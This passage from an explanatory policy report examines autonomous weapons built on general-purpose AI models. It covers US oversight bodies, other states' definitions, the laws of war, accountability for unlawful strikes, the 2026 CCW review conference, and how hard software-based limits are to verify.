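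The president can create such a command himself, but the Senate must confirm its leader, and its special purchasing powers may require legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In early December, the Pentagon set an early January deadline for plans to name a leader.

Project Meridian, announced on the same day, is meant to work out what future wars will require. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is setting it up, and its directors are Elon Musk, Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk's companies are competing in the orchestrator challenge and Anduril makes autonomous aircraft, so Musk and Luckey could recommend that the armed forces buy their own companies' products.

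The directors know more about the technology than most officials do, and a planning project does not award contracts. Turse reports that the document authorising the project has only four paragraphs. A published rule barring the directors from any recommendation that affects their companies would address much of the criticism.

Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, told Turse that the new command was meant to cut out oversight by deploying untested weapons. His claim goes further than the public evidence supports, because the directive's testing requirements apply no matter how the Pentagon buys a weapon. But an organisation that buys, tests and uses the same weapon has less reason to report that it doesn't work.

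Programmes also do not always seem to follow the existing rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that any programme broke the directive. However, the senior officials would have to see a monitoring plan before approving the use of an autonomous weapon.

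### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked for information instead of setting its own limits. Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive and to report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. Members may learn of a revised directive or an urgent waiver even if the public does not, but none of these provisions requires a person to approve a strike.

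The 2026 act also required the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing AI models and to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek out of its systems. The ban could affect companies that build military models on open-weight ones, and Scout AI has declined to say whether it uses Chinese models.

For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed its own version of the new command, with a separate budget, career paths and authority to run operational tests. Only the Senate's bill included the provision. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the annual defence bill as weak.

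### Other states

Britain's policy is close to the American one. Its Ministry of Defence stated in 2022 that weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance, so drones confined to a wood for ten minutes might comply without anyone approving each strike.

British doctrine from 2017 used a much stricter definition, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Almost no weapon of the time met it. Companies now advertise orchestrators as understanding a commander's intent, which would make the definition more relevant, but the Ministry of Defence no longer uses it.

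China's definition is also narrow. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it described its concern as weapons that are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the circumstances, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. A tank-hunting drone would fall outside this definition if it had an abort button or if its model stopped learning before it left the factory. China can therefore oppose weapons that meet its definition and still develop many that the Pentagon would call autonomous. In 2022 it made a similar distinction between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its state-owned arms maker Norinco has advertised a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek.

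At the same talks in 2019, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned system, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any operator involvement. A drone that destroys itself on impact is arguably ordnance, so the definition might exclude the V2U, which CSIS believes can choose its own targets.

Ukraine has not published a detailed equivalent of the American directive. Its digital ministry left defence out of the AI regulation it outlined in 2024. Human control there seems to depend more on practice than on published rules, and that practice could change if jamming gets worse. Israel has said at the UN talks that human judgement will always be part of the process, but it has not published detailed rules on how much time or information the person making the judgement must have.

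China, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States differ more in how they describe their weapons than in what they build. In 2023, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic listed all five among the countries investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons.

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force, and defence remains largely a matter for member states. If a company later sells a military system for civilian use, the act applies to that use. However, the EU's defence fund cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes against people.

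### Rules for models and rules for weapons

Most of these rules apply to the weapon as a whole, and only a few deal with the model inside it:

| Rule | Does it address general-purpose models? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only through general requirements for AI in weapons |
| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | Yes, on buying, testing and controlling them |
| US defence act for 2026 | Yes, on assessing them and excluding DeepSeek |
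| British policy of 2022 | Only as part of AI in defence |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but not military systems built from them |

There is a good argument for judging the whole weapon rather than the model alone, since the same model may be safe in a scout drone and dangerous in an armed one. A rule based on the type of model could also go out of date quickly.

Some problems with autonomous weapons start in the general-purpose model they use. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells such a model in Europe must document it and, if it is among the most powerful, also assess and reduce serious risks. Those duties can apply even if a defence company later adapts the model through further training. They do not cover the finished weapon, and the act does not require anyone to check whether that training removed the model's safeguards.

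The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires auditable technology and data sources in weapons, but it does not specifically call for a record of the base model. The Pentagon tracks models that write software more closely. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a September 2026 instruction that requires developers to record which models, versions and important datasets they used. The instruction also requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

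Such a record would help reviewers find a flaw that several weapons share. If the Pentagon approves a drone, a truck and a boat in separate reviews, the directive doesn't require anyone to check whether all three use the same base model.

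## International law and negotiations

Soldiers and states have legal duties in every attack, however their government defines autonomy. Most of the relevant duties are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 members. The United States and Israel never joined, though both accept its most basic rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians, as customary law that binds every state. Because these duties fall on people rather than machines, an officer who releases a drone that chooses its own targets has to make the legal judgements before knowing what the drone will find.

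### What the law requires of an attack

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. When in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat them as one. A model outputs a score, and the protocol doesn't specify which score amounts to doubt, so someone has to choose a threshold before the drone takes off. In the earlier example of ten tanks among 1,000 vehicles, two-thirds of the detector's alarms were false. A commander who knew that and let the drones attack on every alarm could hardly claim to be complying with the rule of distinction.

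A general model makes the principle of distinction harder to apply because it accepts targets described in words. A military lawyer can review a homing kit's fixed list of target categories and remove "civilian car", but can't review every phrase an officer might type. The phrase "whatever is supplying that battery" could mean an army truck one day and a farmer's van the next, and the van is a lawful target only because of how it is being used.

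Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Much of that advantage depends on the commander's plan, which a camera can't show. Destroying a tank that guards a bridge is a large advantage if troops must cross within the hour, and a much smaller one once they are across. A general model could take the plan into account if someone described it in words, which a homing kit can't do. But nobody has shown that a model weighs civilian harm against military advantage as a reasonable commander would.

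An orchestrator can also split one attack into pieces that each look harmless. If it plans ten strikes around a market, each with a 10 percent chance of killing one bystander, the chance of at least one death is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the expected number of deaths is one. Checking each strike separately would show only ten small risks, but the commander has to judge the whole plan.

Attackers must take precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If a drone loses its link to the pilot, only the drone can cancel the attack. This is the best legal argument for a more capable model, because a drone that notices a bus pulling up can break off an attack that a simpler drone would complete. An army that had such drones but used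 unguided shells instead might breach its duty to choose the less harmful weapon. The argument depends on measured performance, since a drone that notices the bus half the time is a much weaker precaution than a pilot who is still connected.

### Reviewing a weapon that accepts any order

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy. States review their own weapons and rarely publish the results.

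Legal reviewers usually start from the weapon's intended use. A general model has no single intended use, so they can either review a few uses and forbid the rest, or approve the model broadly on evidence from a small part of what it might do. The first option is safer but removes much of the flexibility the army paid for. Reviewers also need to know how often the model errs, so the difficulties of testing it make the legal review harder.

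Some software may go without legal review. A government could class an orchestrator as a planning tool instead of a weapon because it contains no explosive. But Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also covers any new "means or method of warfare", and software that picks targets for a hundred drones fits that phrase well.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose a tank-hunting drone destroys a combine harvester and kills the driver. The strike may not be unlawful at all, because an honest mistake is usually no breach if the attacker took all feasible precautions. If it was unlawful, four parties might answer for it:

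| Party | Usual ground for responsibility | What a general model makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knowingly attacking a civilian, or approving a strike recklessly | The operator may have seen only the label "tank" |
| Commander | Ordering an unlawful attack, or failing to prevent subordinates' crimes | Foreseeing the error; a model is not a subordinate who can commit a crime |
| State | Its forces broke the law, whatever any individual intended | Outsiders need the state's own records to prove the breach |
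| Developer | Knowingly assisting a crime, or supplying a defective product | Tracing the error to a training decision |

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some international courts have also accepted recklessness, but the International Criminal Court's statute normally does not. A commander who has read that his drones often mistake harvesters for tanks is therefore easier to prosecute than one whose army never measured the error. This gives armies an incentive not to test, which a legal duty to test would partly correct.

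It is hard to hold a weapon's developer responsible. Its engineers may have worked years earlier without knowing where the weapon would be used, and American courts often protect defence contractors that built what the government specified. The state is usually the most realistic party to hold responsible, and it can pay compensation without anyone being found guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down their airliner.

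Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argued in its statement on responsibility at UN talks in March 2026 that accountability is only possible if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is convincing for individual guilt, because a court can hardly blame an operator for something he could neither foresee nor stop. The argument is weaker for states, which can owe compensation for what their armed forces do whether or not a particular person had control.

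### The draft rules from Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to hold an informal meeting of experts.

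From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked under a mandate for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). States could therefore draft rules together without first agreeing whether those rules would be legally binding.

The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any use whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For other weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, as well as the duration, area and number of those attacks, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time.

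Whether a weapon run by a general model would be lawful depends partly on how states read the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate. A strict reading would rule out a drone that accepts any order in any setting, because nobody can predict what it will do. Under a looser reading, its owners could comply by limiting its effects, for example by confining it to a wood for ten minutes and allowing it one strike, even though the model would remain unpredictable. The draft also says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. A model coordinating several drones could still send a second drone behind a building inside the search area, but it could not move the search area across a river without human intervention.

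The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, several delegations regretted what it left out, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France said the missing points included legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's power to change its mission parameters, and the practical side of accountability. The United States agreed that the group had needed more time to discuss when states should review modifications.

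The December draft had asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This would have covered updating a model approved for targeting tanks so that it also targets fuel trucks. States have agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, but not on what to do when a software update changes one.

That description may cover more than it first appears to. On the last day of the talks, the group's chair said for the record that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function, according to another United Nations transcript. On this reading, a munition drone that can be set either to wait for confirmation or to attack by itself counts as autonomous, even if its owners only ever use the first setting. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, by contrast, exempts semi-autonomous weapons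 based partly on how the Pentagon intends them to function. Like the directive, the chair also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets, such as any T-72.

Turkey joined the consensus only with reservations. It said the report creates no new obligations, that control need not mean constant human control, and that no state has to share source code or training data.

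### The Red Cross's proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted stricter rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions so that the text does more than restate existing law. One is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and surrendering or wounded soldiers at significant risk. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

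The second would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers, but a weapon whose strike time is not set by a person may hit it afterwards. Earlier versions of the text included a restriction of this kind.

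The ICRC's proposed rules would allow an autonomous weapon to attack tanks but not a van supplying an artillery battery. Recognising a tank takes little reasoning about context, so the rules would exclude many of the targets for which a general model has an advantage over a narrow one. A supporter of general models would call that a waste of the technology, but the ICRC could reply that those are also the targets a model is most likely to get wrong.

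The ban on targeting people refers to a weapon's "target profile", which an inspector can examine in older weapons. In a system that accepts written orders, an officer's order may itself define the profile, so a treaty would have to regulate the orders as well as the machine.

### What the review conference decided

Support for negotiating on the draft grew quickly. At the group's session in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) counted more than 70 by the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. All but a few of these were parties to the convention.

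The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on rules. About 100 states wanted binding rules, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

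Nations agreed to give the UN expert group two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group can also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement that left the path to a binding treaty open. The ICRC regretted it as a missed opportunity. In Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International calls the extension "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

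The group's old mandate was to develop elements for an instrument, and its new one is to develop the instrument itself. But the instrument doesn't have to be binding, and because the consensus rule still applies, Russia or the United States could block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

### Votes and declarations elsewhere

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions don't bind anyone. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

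| Vote in the full Assembly | For | Against | Abstained | Votes against included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, India |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, North Korea |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States, Israel |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third, which called on the CCW's parties to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution. The ICRC says 163 states used it to call for negotiations on an instrument. Far fewer pressed for binding rules in Geneva, and some governments may find it easier to support a general call than a specific treaty.

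In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states, not including China and Russia, had endorsed by late 2024. The declaration is not legally binding. It calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, testing, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It also says that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, a requirement that is hard to meet with a model that accepts almost any order.

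Governments have also met at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. Russia endorsed none of the three texts. The summits have thus lost support from major military powers even though the commitments are unenforceable.

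### Whether existing law is enough

Both sides agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said such weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States wanted to spell out how existing rules apply and wanted states to voluntarily share information on their practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and against parallel sets of rules. Turkey said the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

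The best argument against a ban is that it could prohibit a weapon that would have spared civilians. Treaties are slow to change, so one written in 2026 might still forbid such a weapon after the evidence for it has improved. But nobody has yet published evidence that such a weapon would spare civilians, and the argument applies much more to drones that target tanks than to those that target people.

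Supporters of a treaty argue that general duties are too vague for machines. Austria warned that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. If each state decides what human control means, one army can require approval for every strike while another approves a whole day's operations in the morning, and both can claim to comply. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that rules need to come before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could otherwise find it increasingly easy to get weapons that target people.

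Whether a state is at war does not reliably predict its position. Ukraine, which depends on drones for its survival, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian. Other states take intermediate positions. Switzerland wants a binding treaty but could accept a mix of binding and political commitments, and France said it could accept a mandate short of negotiation.

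Some observers now suggest leaving the convention and writing a treaty without the states that object. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997. More than 160 states joined that treaty, and the trade in mines nearly disappeared, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Since 2025, five European countries that border Russia or its ally Belarus have withdrawn because they fear an attack. A similar treaty could make anti-personnel autonomous weapons disreputable and rarer, but it would do little to restrain two navies patrolling the same strait if their governments had not signed. South Africa wants negotiations but argued against moving them outside the convention because it feared this would deepen the divisions.

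### Verification when the decisive part is software

Inspectors have enforced arms treaties mostly by counting and measuring. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure without opening the missile. There is no such measurement for AI, because research on the inner workings of neural networks is not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

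An unmanned boat that needs permission to fire may be physically identical to one that doesn't. The difference could be one line in a settings file. Even if an inspector confirmed that the boat required approval, its owners could remove this requirement by radio and restore it before the next inspection.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and check it again on later visits. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A match would show that the software is the same, but not what it does. To establish that the software waits for approval, someone from outside would have to examine or test it, and Turkey has said on record that it will not accept a duty to share source code. Every harmless repair would also change the fingerprint, and the owners could keep a second version to install when a war began.

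In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check strikes without exposing the weapons' software. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of the human decision to attack, and the state would deposit a digital fingerprint of the record at the time. If the strike were later disputed, the state would have to produce the record, and the fingerprint would reveal any changes. This would help courts assign responsibility. But the record can only show that someone pressed a button, not that they had enough time or information to decide, and a state that had broken the rules could claim that the record was lost with the weapon.

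Physical limits are easier to check than a neural network with billions of parameters. Engineers could, for example, build the firing circuit to require a signal from a separate receiver. But the weapon could not fire under jamming, which is when armed forces most want autonomy. Two rival navies could instead agree to keep armed unmanned boats out of a disputed strait. Satellites and patrol aircraft could check much of this without access to either side's software, but the rule would also exclude boats steered by remote control.

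Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. States might exchange their procedures for weapons reviews or notify each other of exercises. These measures take little effort and can reduce misunderstandings, but they would not show whether a state had lied.

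A treaty can be worth having even if nobody can verify it fully. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without an inspection system, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely since. But the 1972 convention on biological weapons also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. Autonomy seems closer to biological weapons in this respect, because it could decide a battle and a state can hide it in ordinary software.

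Captured weapons provide some evidence of whether states are complying with a treaty. If a treaty required human approval for each strike, investigators could expose a breach by showing that a captured weapon, such as Russia's V2U drone, had no parts that would let an operator control it. A state could defeat this method by fitting a receiver that the weapon's software ignores.
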